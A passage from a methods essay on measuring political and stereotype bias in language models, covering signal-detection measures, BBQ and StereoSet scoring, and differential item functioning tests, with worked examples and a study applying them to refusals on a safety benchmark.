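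Model A is equally accurate on both sides, so comparing accuracy would show no difference. For claims that suit the left, z(0.84) is 0.99 and z(0.31) is −0.50, which gives a d' of 1.49 and a c of −0.25. For claims that suit the right, d' is the same but c is +0.25. Model A leans towards judging claims true when they suit the left and false when they suit the right, as a slanted model would.

Model B has the same four rates, arranged differently. Its accuracy is 15 points lower on claims that suit the right, which could easily be mistaken for bias, but it labels half the claims on each side true. Either it has learned less about the claims that suit the right, or those claims are harder. The gap may still matter to users, and it could come from training data that covered one side better.

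A difference in c can also arise without bias. Adding a fixed amount of evidence to every left-suiting claim has the same effect on H and F as lowering the threshold for those claims. If the left-suiting claims, true and false alike, sound more plausible, an impartial model will get Model A's results. No calculation on the same answers can rule this out, so test designers have to address it when they choose the claims. For example, each claim that unemployment fell under a left-wing government could be paired with a similar claim about a right-wing one.

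Signal detection doesn't undo attenuation either. Suppose Model A judged only half the claims from their content and guessed on the rest. Its H and F would be 0.67 and 0.405 for claims that suit the left, and 0.595 and 0.33 for claims that suit the right. Sensitivity would fall from 1.49 to 0.68, and the gap in c between the two sides would fall from 0.50 to 0.20. Gaps are therefore safest to compare across models with similar sensitivity.

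The test also needs many claims. With 100 true and 100 false claims for each side, the 95% margin of error on Model A's gap in c is about ±0.28, so a gap of 0.50 is clear evidence of a difference. With 25 of each, the margin is about ±0.55, and the same gap could be due to chance.

If a model accepts every true claim, d' has no finite value because z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of accepted claims and 1 to the total, so 50 out of 50 becomes 50.5/51, or 0.99. The highest possible d' then depends on the number of claims, which is another reason to use the same number for each side.

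### How well the theory fits language models

The theory predicts that a push towards one answer will move the criterion and leave sensitivity unchanged. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this on six small open-weight base models and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written each German text, so the results may not carry over fully to political claims. The prompt told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Raising this figure moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI". In the other 24, the criterion did not move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both figures.

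Sensitivity (d') was less constant than the theory requires. It changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, and the change was statistically distinguishable from zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons. The theory fit better in the 14 comparisons where the models gave a real mixture of answers. In those, the criterion (c) shifted reliably all 14 times and d' only three times. Reversing the order of the two answer options also moved c by an average of 0.78, more than the gap between the two sides in Model A.

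A political test can avoid much of this by using the same prompts, in both orders, for claims that suit the left and claims that suit the right. Even so, a difference in d' of 0.1 or 0.2 between the sides is too small to interpret if it comes from a single prompt.

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three small models on trivia questions and treated the probability a model gave its own answer as evidence that the answer was correct. Under the theory, raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, should have changed only the criterion, but it also increased sensitivity. The evidence was more spread out for correct answers than for incorrect ones in all 42 conditions, while the formulas for d' and c assume an equal spread.

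Unequal spread can make a pure difference in criterion look like a difference in knowledge. Suppose the spread of evidence for false claims is 0.6 times that for true ones, which is within the range Cacioli found. If a model has an H of 0.84 and an F of 0.31, raising its threshold until F is 0.16 lowers H to 0.76. Its d' then rises from 1.49 to 1.69, although its knowledge hasn't changed.

Graded answers avoid this problem. Laubrock recorded how much more likely each model was to give one answer than the other, then calculated how often a randomly chosen AI text scored higher than a randomly chosen human one. For political claims, researchers can calculate how often a true claim scores higher than a false one. This share does not depend on the model's threshold, and researchers can calculate it separately for each side.

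Laubrock's other experiments give some reason for caution about calling d' "knowledge". On negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated true from false almost perfectly in every model. Yet several base models' answers didn't reflect this distinction until after post-training. A low d' for one side's claims may therefore mean that the model lacks the facts, or that it has them but doesn't use them when it answers.

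### Errors in fact-checking

No published study of recent chatbots seems to report both H and F for each political side, so the evidence on one-sided errors is indirect. Renault and colleagues analysed about 1.67 million fact-checking requests that X users made to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity in 2025. Both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, in line with earlier studies of professional fact-checkers and crowds. But the sample wasn't balanced for truth, so the difference could mean that more of the Republican posts were false, that the chatbots rejected them too readily, or both. The two chatbots agreed on only 52.6% of the posts they both rated, so at least one of them must have made many errors. A test for slant would have to measure whether those errors favoured one side.

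*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models' verdicts on more than 6,000 claims with those of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their overall accuracy is out of date. Without web search, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Giving them summaries of relevant fact-checks raised the best scores to about 0.9, which suggests that most of the errors came from missing information, a problem of sensitivity in signal-detection terms.

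The study also found that OpenAI's search models tended to cite sources with left-leaning audiences and high reliability ratings. This shows a slant in the choice of sources, but not in the verdicts. The main results do not separate errors on claims that suit the left from errors on claims that suit the right, though the same data could probably be split that way.

Verhoeven and colleagues found that their misinformation detector, a classifier trained to flag unreliable news, treated publishers of different political leanings differently. It also performed worse on publishers with few articles in the data, so unfamiliarity could explain part of the difference.

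Training a model to be truthful may introduce a slant. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) studied reward models, which score text so that developers can train chatbots on the scores. Reward models trained to score true statements higher also tended to score left-leaning statements higher. If a chatbot picked up this slant, the slant should appear as a gap in c.

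Testing only false claims can't separate capability from bias. In the German study described earlier, OpenAI's model rejected false claims about the AfD more often than false claims about Die Linke. Testing true claims about both parties as well would have shown whether the model was better at spotting falsehoods about the AfD or more inclined to reject any claim about the party.

### BBQ and the value of saying "unknown"

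BBQ, the benchmark of short scenes described earlier, applies the same idea to social stereotypes. Some of its contexts are ambiguous, so the right answer is "unknown", and others make the answer clear. *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2024) gives the example of a board meeting that started late because a man and a woman were late. One question asks who was the secretary, and another asks who chaired the board. The stereotyped answer is the woman for the first question and the man for the second, so a model that names the woman every time doesn't look biased.

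The score for ambiguous contexts has two parts. The first, s_DIS, looks only at the answers that name a person:

s_DIS = 2 × (share of these answers that match the stereotype) − 1

It is 1 if they all match the stereotype, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. The second part scales this by how often the model makes an error:

s_AMB = (1 − accuracy) × s_DIS

Suppose one model is 95% accurate and 90% of its errors match the stereotype. It scores 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. If a second model is 50% accurate and 60% of its errors match the stereotype, it scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The second model looks two and a half times as biased, although its errors are much closer to random.

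Both rankings are valid. The formula for s_AMB simplifies to the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of counter-stereotyped ones, divided by the number of questions, which is how Hida and colleagues calculate it. This score suits a claim about how often users will see stereotyped answers. The share of errors that match the stereotype is a better measure of the model's tendency when it does name someone, but an accurate model makes few errors, and these may come from unusual questions.

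The same reversal happens with real models. *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's own results for four models from 2024 and early 2025. The last three columns here are calculated from those results. For d' and c, a "hit" is a correct answer in a clear context and a "false alarm" is naming a person in an ambiguous one.

| Model | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, ambiguous | Errors matching the stereotype, ambiguous | s_AMB | d' | c |
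|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 97% | 94% | 0.03 | 2.5 | +0.65 |
| o1 | 93% | 96% | 95% | 0.04 | 3.2 | +0.14 |
| o1-mini | 94% | 88% | 92% | 0.10 | 2.7 | −0.19 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 82% | 88% | 0.14 | 2.7 | −0.42 |

On s_AMB, o3-mini looks about five times as biased as GPT-4o, but a slightly smaller share of its errors match the stereotype. The two models are about equally good at telling clear contexts from ambiguous ones (d'). They differ mainly in the criterion (c), since GPT-4o is reluctant to name anyone and o3-mini names people readily. Most of the gap in the bias score therefore comes from how readily each model names someone. (The values of d' and c are approximate, because a model that names the wrong person in a clear context still counts as having named someone.) GPT-4o's caution also leads it to get more than a quarter of the clear questions wrong.

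Wu and colleagues also tested five open models, but some of their bias scores are hard to believe. In clear contexts about race, all five scored between −0.88 and −0.89, with accuracies from 82% to 99%. BBQ splits the right answers evenly between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped ones, so a model that gets 99% right should score close to zero. The scores probably result from how the study coded the stereotypes.

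At the other end of the ability scale, a model can score well on bias because its answers barely depend on the question. Hida and colleagues tested OPT-13B, an open model from 2022. It got 32% of ambiguous questions and 34% of clear ones right, about what it would get by guessing among three options. In clear contexts, the answers to the two questions about a scene should always differ, but OPT-13B's differed only 3% of the time. Its bias score was 0.12 on a scale from −100 to 100. Llama 2 13B got 53% of the clear questions right but had a bias score of 6.97, so someone choosing between the two on bias score alone would pick OPT-13B, even though it understood less.

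*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) removed the "unknown" option from BBQ's ambiguous contexts, so that ten open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-35B, had to choose between the two people. On the gender questions, they chose the stereotyped answer between 53% and 67% of the time. When the researchers instead asked yes-or-no questions about one person at a time, the difference between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped versions was at most four percentage points.

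These figures are not comparable with standard BBQ scores, but they remove the effect of how readily a model says "unknown". They also show that a model can have a stereotyped preference that its usual caution hides. The preference grew with model size, which could mean that larger models are more stereotyped, although attenuation would produce the same trend.

### StereoSet's combined score

StereoSet, a benchmark that Moin Nadeem and colleagues released in 2020, measures ability and stereotyping separately and then combines them. Each item offers three ways to complete a sentence or continue a text: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that makes no sense. The language modelling score, L, is the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one. The stereotype score, S, is the percentage of items on which it prefers the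 stereotype to its opposite, with 50 as the ideal. The combined score is

L × min(S, 100 − S)/50

A perfect model scores 100 and a model that always chooses the stereotype scores 0. A model that chooses at random gets L = 50 and S = 50, for a combined score of 50. Including L is sensible because it stops such a model from getting full marks for having no stereotypes.

Very different models can get the same combined score. With L = 90 and S = 60, the score is 90 × 40/50 = 72. With L = 72 and S = 50, it is also 72. The first model is more capable but prefers stereotypes, while the second is weaker and shows no preference. The score can also rise while stereotyping gets worse. If a new version of a model raises L from 70 to 90 and S from 55 to 62, its score goes up from 63 to 68.4, and its developer could truthfully report a better result on a bias benchmark.

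Taking the smaller of S and 100 − S also hides the direction of the bias, since 40 and 60 count the same. If S is 70 on items about one group and 30 on items about another, the average is 50, the ideal score. Publishing L and S separately for each group would avoid both problems, although an S near 50 still means little when L is also near 50.

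## Testing single questions for differential item functioning

When two groups of models score differently on a forty-item political test, the gap may come from all the items or from three badly chosen ones. Two groups can also get the same total while differing on half the items. An analysis of differential item functioning (DIF) compares models of equal ability from the two groups on each item separately. For example, it might compare two developers' models on a factual question whose correct answer suits the left.

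### The procedure

1. Make a table with one row per model and one column per item, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model gets one row however many times the researchers ran it.
2. Add a column for the model's group and one for its ability. The ability score should come from outside the political test, for instance from matched non-political items.
3. Sort the models into bands of similar ability, with the same cut-offs for both groups.
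4. Within each band, count the right and wrong answers in each group.
5. Combine the bands into one effect size, and calculate how easily chance could produce it.
6. Repeat this for every item, then raise the standard of evidence to allow for the number of items.

Steps 4 and 5 are the Mantel–Haenszel method, which Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published in 1959 for medical studies. *Differential Item Performance and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1988) adapted it to test items, and the Educational Testing Service (ETS) made it a standard check on its exams.

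### Two items and 80 models

Suppose 40 reference models and 40 focal models answer two items. (The models and answers in this section's worked examples are invented.) Thirty of the reference models are in the high-ability band and ten are in the low one. The focal models are split the other way, with ten in the high band and thirty in the low. The table shows how many in each group got each item right.

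| | Low band, reference | Low band, focal | High band, reference | High band, focal | All reference | All focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 4 of 10 | 12 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 70% | 50% |
| Item 2 | 2 of 10 | 12 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 50% | 50% |

Item 1 has a raw gap of 20 points, but within each band the groups do equally well, at 40% in the low band and 80% in the high band. The gap is impact, because it correctly reflects the larger share of able models in the reference group.

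On Item 2, the focal models do 20 points better in both bands. The raw scores are equal because this advantage happens to cancel the effect of the models' lower ability, so the totals alone would not reveal the advantage.

The Mantel–Haenszel method summarises the bands in a common odds ratio:

α = Σ(R₁F₀/n) / Σ(R₀F₁/n)

R₁ and R₀ are the numbers of reference models that got the item right and wrong in a band, F₁ and F₀ are the same for focal models, and n is the number of models in the band. For Item 1, the numerator is 4 × 18/40 + 24 × 2/40 = 3.0 and the denominator is 6 × 12/40 + 6 × 8/40 = 3.0, so α is 1. For Item 2, the numerator is 2 × 18/40 + 18 × 2/40 = 1.8 and the denominator is 8 × 12/40 + 12 × 8/40 = 4.8, so α is 0.375. This means a reference model's odds of a right answer on Item 2 are 0.375 times those of a focal model of similar ability.

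The significance test compares the number of right answers from reference models with the number expected if group made no difference. In the low band of Item 2, 14 of the 40 models answered correctly, so the expected number for the ten reference models is 3.5. In the high band, the expected number for the 30 reference models is 19.5. The expected total is therefore 23, and the actual total was 20. The variance of the count is 1.75 in each band, or 3.5 in total. With the usual half-point correction for whole-number counts, the chi-square statistic is (3 − 0.5)²/3.5 = 1.79. The p-value is about 0.18, so chance could easily produce a difference this large.

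Two bands keep the arithmetic short, but they are too wide for real use. If the reference group is more able overall, its models will probably be more able within each band too. If that gap within bands is 0.4 on the ability scale and the item has a discrimination of 1.5, the log-odds differ by about 0.6 in favour of the reference group, even on an item with no DIF. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, sorted school pupils into ten bands. With 80 models, ten bands would hold about eight each, and a band with models from only one group adds nothing to either sum. Four or five bands might be a reasonable compromise, and the analyst should check whether moving the cut-offs changes the result.

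### The ETS classes

ETS multiplies the natural logarithm of α by −2.35 to put the difference on the scale it uses for item difficulty. A negative value means the item favours the reference group, and a positive value means it favours the focal group. Item 1 has a value of 0. The logarithm of 0.375 is −0.98, so Item 2 has a value of about +2.3.

As Maeda and Lu set out the rule, ETS then puts the item in one of three classes, ignoring the sign:

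| Class | Size | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | Below 1, or any size without the evidence | Any size counts as A if it is not significantly different from 0 |
| B, intermediate | At least 1, and not in class C | Significantly different from 0 |
| C, large | At least 1.5 | Significantly greater than 1 |

If half of one group gets an item right, a value of 1 means that about 60% of equally able respondents in the other group do, and 1.5 means about 65%. Differences this big are unusual in professionally written exams. Maeda and Lu compared boys with girls on roughly 42,000 school items and found that 6% of the items reached 1 in either direction and 1.2% reached 1.5.

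Item 2, at 2.3, is well past the size limit for class C, but the estimate is too imprecise for the item to qualify. Within one band, the variance of the log odds ratio is the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts, which for the low band is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/12 + 1/18 = 0.76. The high band has the same four counts in a different order. Averaging two equally informative bands halves the variance to 0.38, which makes the standard error 0.62, or 1.45 after multiplying by 2.35. Class C requires the value to exceed 1 by at least 1.645 standard errors (taking a one-sided 5% test), so it would need to be about 3.4. With the same percentages, item 2 would need roughly 135 models in each group to reach class C.

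The rule puts Item 2 in class A, with the negligible items, because its value is not significantly different from zero. Yet the 95% range for its odds ratio runs from 0.11 to 1.26, which includes both no difference and a very large one. Anyone applying the ETS classes to language models should publish the effect size and its range beside the letter, or readers will take "A" to mean that the item is free of differential item functioning. Even when samples are large, the rule for class C often has low detection rates, as Zwick (2012) found in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*.

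ETS also describes DIF in percentage points. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, pair the Mantel–Haenszel test with standardisation, which averages the difference in percentage correct across the bands, weighting each band by its number of focal respondents. For Item 2, the result is 20 percentage points. This is probably the better headline figure for a report on language models, since few readers can easily interpret log odds.

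### Testing forty items

An analyst who tests 40 items at the 5% level should expect about two flags even if no item has DIF. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the American testing organisation ACT, notes that when only about 5% of exam items are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags may be false alarms. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also misses some items that do have DIF.

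The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 40 items, the analyst flags an item only if its p-value is below 0.00125, which corresponds to a chi-square of at least 10.4. This keeps the chance of even one false flag below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false flags among all the flags. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/40, the second with 0.05 × 2/40, and so on. The analyst then flags every item up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold.

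Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.002 and 0.003, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni flags one item. Benjamini–Hochberg flags three, because its limits for them are 0.00125, 0.0025 and 0.00375. Benjamini–Hochberg suits screening, where someone will read the flagged items anyway, while Bonferroni is better for a public claim that a particular item is unfair to one developer's models.

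Another option is to set the cut-off by simulation. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) simulated 5,000 sets of DIF-free answers to a safety benchmark and used the largest statistic as their cut-off.

### Logistic regression

Bands throw away information, and a single odds ratio assumes that the group difference is about the same at every level of ability. Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers proposed a method in 1990 that needs neither. It predicts each model's answer to an item from its ability, its group and the product of the two:

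log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁T + β₂G + β₃TG

T is the ability score, and G is 0 for reference models and 1 for focal ones. If only β₀ and β₁ differ from zero, group has no effect once ability is accounted for, and the item has no DIF. If β₂ differs from zero and β₃ does not, one group has the same advantage in log-odds at every level of ability, which is uniform DIF. If β₃ differs from zero, the advantage grows, shrinks or reverses as ability rises, which is non-uniform DIF. In terms of the item curve, uniform DIF is a difference in difficulty between the groups, while non-uniform DIF involves a difference in discrimination.

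Item 2 has uniform DIF. With T as 0 for the low band and 1 for the high band, the log-odds are −1.39 and 0.41 for reference models and −0.41 and 1.39 for focal models. The focal models' log-odds are 0.98 higher in both bands, so β₂ is 0.98 and β₃ is zero. The effect is the same size as before, because exp(0.98) is about 2.67, or 1/0.375.

Now take a third item:

| | Low band | High band | Overall |
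|---|---|---|---|
| Reference models | 2 of 10 | 24 of 30 | 65% |
| Focal models | 12 of 30 | 6 of 10 | 45% |

The focal models are 20 points ahead of the reference models in the low band and 20 points behind in the high one. These differences cancel, so the common odds ratio is exactly 1 and the Mantel–Haenszel method detects no DIF. Logistic regression gives a slope of 2.77 for reference models and 0.81 for focal ones, so β₃ is −1.96. With so few models, even this difference in slope has a p-value of about 0.09.

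Rogers and Swaminathan (1993), in *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures*, found the same contrast in simulations. Logistic regression detected non-uniform DIF better than Mantel–Haenszel and uniform DIF equally well, although its test statistic was unreliable for very difficult, highly discriminating items. An analyst who prefers Mantel–Haenszel can add a separate test for a trend in the odds ratios across the bands. Penfield (2003), in *Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity*, found that this combination detected DIF well and produced few false alarms.

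Non-uniform DIF deserves more attention in slant tests than it usually gets in school exams, because attenuation produces it. Suppose the correct answer about a claim favors the political right. Weak models from two developers guess, and are correct half the time. Among strong models, 90% of one developer's and 70% of the other's answer correctly. The odds ratio is 1 among the weak models and 3.9 among the strong ones. A single odds ratio for all the models would fall between these values, depending mainly on how many weak models the researchers included.

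The regression can be tested in two ways. A targeted test adds one term at a time, first β₂ and then β₃. A general test adds both at once. Paek (2009), in *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression*, compared them on simulated 41-item exams. With 100 respondents per group and a ten-point difference between the groups, the targeted test for uniform DIF found the item 39% of the time and the general test 32%. The general test spends part of its evidence looking for an interaction that isn't there. On Item 2, the targeted test has a p-value of 0.09 and the general one 0.25. (The figure of 0.09 is lower than the earlier 0.18 mostly because this test has no half-point correction.)

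Paek also compared three ways of calculating significance. The differences were small, but the Wald test, which Swaminathan and Rogers had used, did worse than the likelihood-ratio and score tests throughout. The score test for uniform DIF is almost the same calculation as the Mantel–Haenszel chi-square, so the choice between logistic regression and Mantel–Haenszel matters less than it seems when the DIF is uniform and the ability measure is the same.

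Using the ability score directly assumes that the log-odds of a right answer rise in a straight line with it. Guessing breaks this assumption. On a three-option item, even the weakest models are right a third of the time, so the line should flatten at the bottom. If one group has most of the weak models, this flattening can appear in the regression as a group difference. Plotting the share of right answers by ability band is a quick way to check for it.

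### Item curves and anchors

Logistic regression treats the ability score as exact, but the score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. Suppose the reference models average 28 out of 40 on the ability test and the focal models 20, and that the test's reliability is 0.8, meaning that a fifth of the variation within each group is noise. A reference model that scores 24 is below its group's average, so noise probably lowered its score, and the best estimate of its true score is 28 − 0.8 × 4 = 24.8. Noise probably raised the score of a focal model with 24, and its estimate is 20 + 0.8 × 4 = 23.2. When the two are matched on 24, the reference model's estimated true score is therefore 1.6 points higher, which can look like DIF in its favour. With a reliability of 0.95, the gap would be only 0.4 points, so the most direct remedy is a longer ability test, which would be more reliable.

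The item-response likelihood-ratio test deals with this by estimating ability and the item curves together. The analyst first fits a model in which the studied item has the same difficulty and discrimination for both groups, while the groups' average abilities may differ. The analyst then fits a second model in which the item's difficulty and discrimination may also differ between groups. If there is no DIF, twice the improvement in log-likelihood follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, so it should exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time.

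The method needs anchor items to place the two groups on a common scale. In a slant test, matched non-political items are the natural anchors for studying the political ones. Using other political items as anchors would hide any slant they share with the item being tested. The method also assumes that the chosen curve shape fits the items and that a single ability explains performance on the anchors.

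Item response theory (IRT) makes sense when there are hundreds of respondents, or when models have answered different subsets of the items and their total scores aren't comparable. A few dozen models are too few to estimate separate curves for each group reliably. Kondratek and Grudniewska (2014), in *Comparison of Mantel–Haenszel with IRT procedures for DIF detection*, also found the simpler Mantel–Haenszel method more powerful for detecting uniform DIF.

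However, the simpler method and the curves can lead to different conclusions about whether an item shows DIF. Holland and Thayer showed that identical curves guarantee an odds ratio of 1 under the Rasch model (Zwick, 1989, *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*). That model assumes that all items discriminate equally, which is often badly wrong for language-model benchmarks. A Mantel–Haenszel flag on an item with unusually high or low discrimination is therefore worth checking with another method.

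### Several items at once

Slant may shift many items, each too slightly to be noticed. *A Procedure to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items* (Shealy and Stout, 1991) presents the test later called SIBTEST, which was designed for this situation. In their account, answers depend on the target ability that a test is meant to measure and also on nuisance traits. DIF arises when respondents with equal target ability differ on a nuisance trait. In a slant test with right answers, the nuisance trait could be the slant itself or knowledge of one country's politics.

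The method splits the items into a valid subtest, which measures only the target ability, and a studied subtest. It then compares the groups' average scores on the studied items among respondents with the same score on the valid ones:

β = Σ pₖ(Rₖ − Fₖ)

Rₖ and Fₖ are the average scores of reference and focal respondents who got k valid items right, and pₖ is the share of focal respondents who got k right. A positive β means the studied items disadvantage the focal group. Dividing β by its standard error gives a statistic that is roughly normal if there is no DIF.

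The gain comes from adding items together. Suppose the 80 models from the earlier example answer ten items whose true answers suit the right. On each, reference models get 50% in the low band and 80% in the high one, and focal models do ten points worse in both. For a single item, β is 0.10 and its standard error is 0.14, so the statistic is only 0.7. For all ten items, β is 1.0 and the standard error is 0.45, so the statistic is 2.2 and the two-sided p-value is 0.03. (This assumes that a model's answers to the ten items are independent once its ability is known. If they tend to go together, the standard error is larger.)

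Testing items in bundles works well for a slant test, because the researcher can put the items that suit the right in one bundle and those that suit the left in another, and test each. The two kinds should not be mixed, since a slant that lowers scores on one and raises them on the other would cancel out. The researcher should also fix the bundles before anyone looks at the answers. Otherwise, the researcher could pick the items with the largest gaps.

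SIBTEST doesn't assume any particular curve, and it corrects for the luck problem described above by adjusting both groups' averages to the same estimated ability. In Shealy and Stout's simulations in *A Model-Based Standardization Approach that Separates True Bias/DIF from Group Ability Differences* (1993), this correction prevented the extra false flags that a difference in ability usually causes, and SIBTEST did about as well as Mantel–Haenszel on single items. But SIBTEST needs a valid subtest, and Shealy and Stout consider finding one a very difficult problem that no statistic can settle. They leave it to expert judgement or outside data. Awuor (2008) found in *Effect of Unequal Sample Sizes on the Power of DIF Detection* that Mantel–Haenszel controls false flags better than SIBTEST when the groups differ greatly in size.

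Regularised methods also use all the items together, estimating a group difference for each item in one model while penalising those differences. The lasso penalises their absolute size, which sets small differences to exactly zero and leaves only the larger ones. The analyst doesn't have to choose anchors in advance, because the items with a difference of zero serve as anchors. The method therefore assumes that most items are free of DIF, so it suits a benchmark with a few badly translated questions better than a political test.

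A ridge penalty on the squared differences shrinks every estimate without setting any to zero. It is useful when there are few models, because the noisiest estimates shrink most. Suppose, based on earlier tests, that true differences in log-odds between groups have a standard deviation of about 0.5. For Item 2, with an estimate of 0.98 and a variance of 0.38, the shrunken estimate is roughly 0.98 × 0.25/(0.25 + 0.38) = 0.39. On the ETS scale, the estimate drops from 2.3 to 0.9, which is a more sensible guess at the true difference if 0.5 is about right.

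For most slant tests with right answers, logistic regression on an outside ability score is a good first choice, with Mantel–Haenszel as a check that doesn't assume the log-odds of a right answer change linearly with ability. SIBTEST is better for claims about a whole set of items.

### Opinion items

An opinion item has no correct answer, so the table records how far right each answer is, and the analyst has to decide what models must share to count as "equal". For example, the counts for item 1 can be read as right-wing answers to an opinion item, and the bands as the models' overall positions on the questionnaire, with left-leaning models in the low band and right-leaning ones in the high band. The arithmetic is unchanged, so the odds ratio is still 1. The reference models give more right-wing answers to this item because they are further right in general.

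A psychometrician checking the questionnaire would be satisfied with that result, since the item fits in with the rest. But a researcher studying slant wants to know whether the reference models are further right, and matching on overall position removes that difference. Matching on ability instead would keep it, so if the two groups were equally able, the item would show the full gap of 70% against 50%.

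Matching on ability therefore tests an item for slant, while matching on position tests whether it fits the pattern of the other items. The second test helps find topics on which a developer's models depart from their usual politics, or statements that mean something different to one group.

Matching models on overall position has a side effect when the position score comes from the same items being tested. Suppose the focal models are 20 points further left than the reference models on five of 20 items and identical on the rest. Their average is then five points further left, so compared with reference models at the same overall position, they look about 15 points further left on the five items and five points further right on the other fifteen. Analysts often drop the flagged items from the matching score and rerun the test. Zwick's review found that this helps when the DIF runs mostly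 in one direction but can reduce detection when it is balanced. DIF is balanced when a group is unusually left-wing on some topics and unusually right-wing on others.

Most opinion items have four or five ordered options, and collapsing them into left and right loses information. Zumbo (1999), in *A Handbook on the Theory and Methods of Differential Item Functioning (DIF)*, treats both kinds of item in one framework by replacing ordinary logistic regression with an ordinal version. For each cut between neighbouring options, it models the odds of an answer at least that far right:

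log-odds of answering option j or further right = τⱼ + β₁M + β₂G + β₃MG

M is the matching variable, and τⱼ is a separate constant for each cut. The tests of β₂ and β₃ work as before. The R package lordif automates the procedure, and *Exercise 15 DIF analysis of polytomous questionnaire items using ordinal logistic regression* applies it to a health questionnaire. The package matches respondents on the trait it estimates from the questionnaire, so with political items it matches them on position. An analyst who wants to match on ability has to fit the regression separately.

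To match models on both position and ability, the regression needs the product of the two as well as each variable, because attenuation makes a weak model's answers depend less on its position than a strong model's do. For an item with four options, the regression then has three constants and at least four coefficients to estimate from one answer per model. With 80 models, fitting the regression only to those that pass a comprehension test may be more reliable.

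The ordinal model also assumes that a group difference is the same at every cut, and answering habits can violate this. Suppose two groups of equally able models answer an item as follows:

| | Strongly left | Left | Right | Strongly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference models | 10% | 60% | 25% | 5% |
| Focal models | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

In both groups, 70% of the answers are on the left, and the only difference is that the focal models prefer the "strongly" options. But if the options are scored from 1 to 4, the focal average is 1.90 and the reference average is 2.25. Maeda and Lu give the usual effect size for such items, the difference between the matched groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Here it is −0.35/0.89, or −0.39. The threshold for a large difference is 0.25 in either direction, so with enough models this item would be put in class C, and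 a reader would conclude that the focal models are much further left on the issue.

Penfield, Gattamorta and Childs (2009) recommend looking at each step between options separately, because a single figure for the whole item can't show which steps differ between the groups. In the example, 90% of reference answers and 50% of focal answers are to the right of "strongly left", while the step from left to right shows no difference. The groups differ in how strongly they word their answers, and the same check on other items would show whether this difference appears throughout the test.

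A habit of agreeing produces a different pattern, because it pushes answers left or right depending on each item's keying. An analyst will notice this quickly by sorting the flagged items by keying before sorting them by topic.

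## Reading flagged questions when the models are few and related

After an item is flagged, the researcher still has to find out why the groups answered it differently, and whether enough independent models took the test for the difference to mean anything. The closest worked example with real models is the October 2026 study by Stewart and colleagues, which concerns refusals of harmful requests rather than politics. A political test would run into the same problems.

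### Thirteen flags on a safety benchmark

The data came from HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard that combines several safety tests. On three of the four relevant tests, models passed 92–94% of items, which left too few failures to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, they passed 67%. HarmBench has 199 direct requests for something harmful, 99 requests embedded in a longer scenario and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two language models graded every answer, and an answer passed only if both gave it full marks. The resulting table covered 81 models and 398 items.

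Stewart and colleagues compared only developers with at least eight models, which left OpenAI with 21 and Anthropic with 11. They estimated each model's overall tendency to refuse, sorted the models into three bands by this estimate, and calculated the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio for each item. They then simulated 5,000 sets of answers in which every item worked identically for both developers, and recorded the largest log odds ratio in each set. They flagged a real item only if its log odds ratio exceeded 95% of these maxima.

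Thirteen items passed this strict cutoff. The researchers then gave each model a separate refusal score for each kind of request and matched the models on the score for the item's kind, which left only one flag. With logistic regression, the number of flags fell from 17 to two.

| Models matched on | Items | Flags, strict cutoff | Flags, ordinary 5% cutoff for each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall refusal | 398 | 13 | 94 |
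| Refusal of direct requests | 199 | 0 | 27 |
| Refusal of requests in scenarios | 99 | 1 | 16 |
| Refusal of copyright requests | 100 | 0 | 7 |

The last column suggests that narrower matching explained much but not all of the difference between the developers. It cut the number of items past the ordinary cutoff from 94 to 50, but chance alone would put only about 20 of the 398 there. When the researchers matched models by subject instead, two of the 67 cybercrime items still had strict flags.

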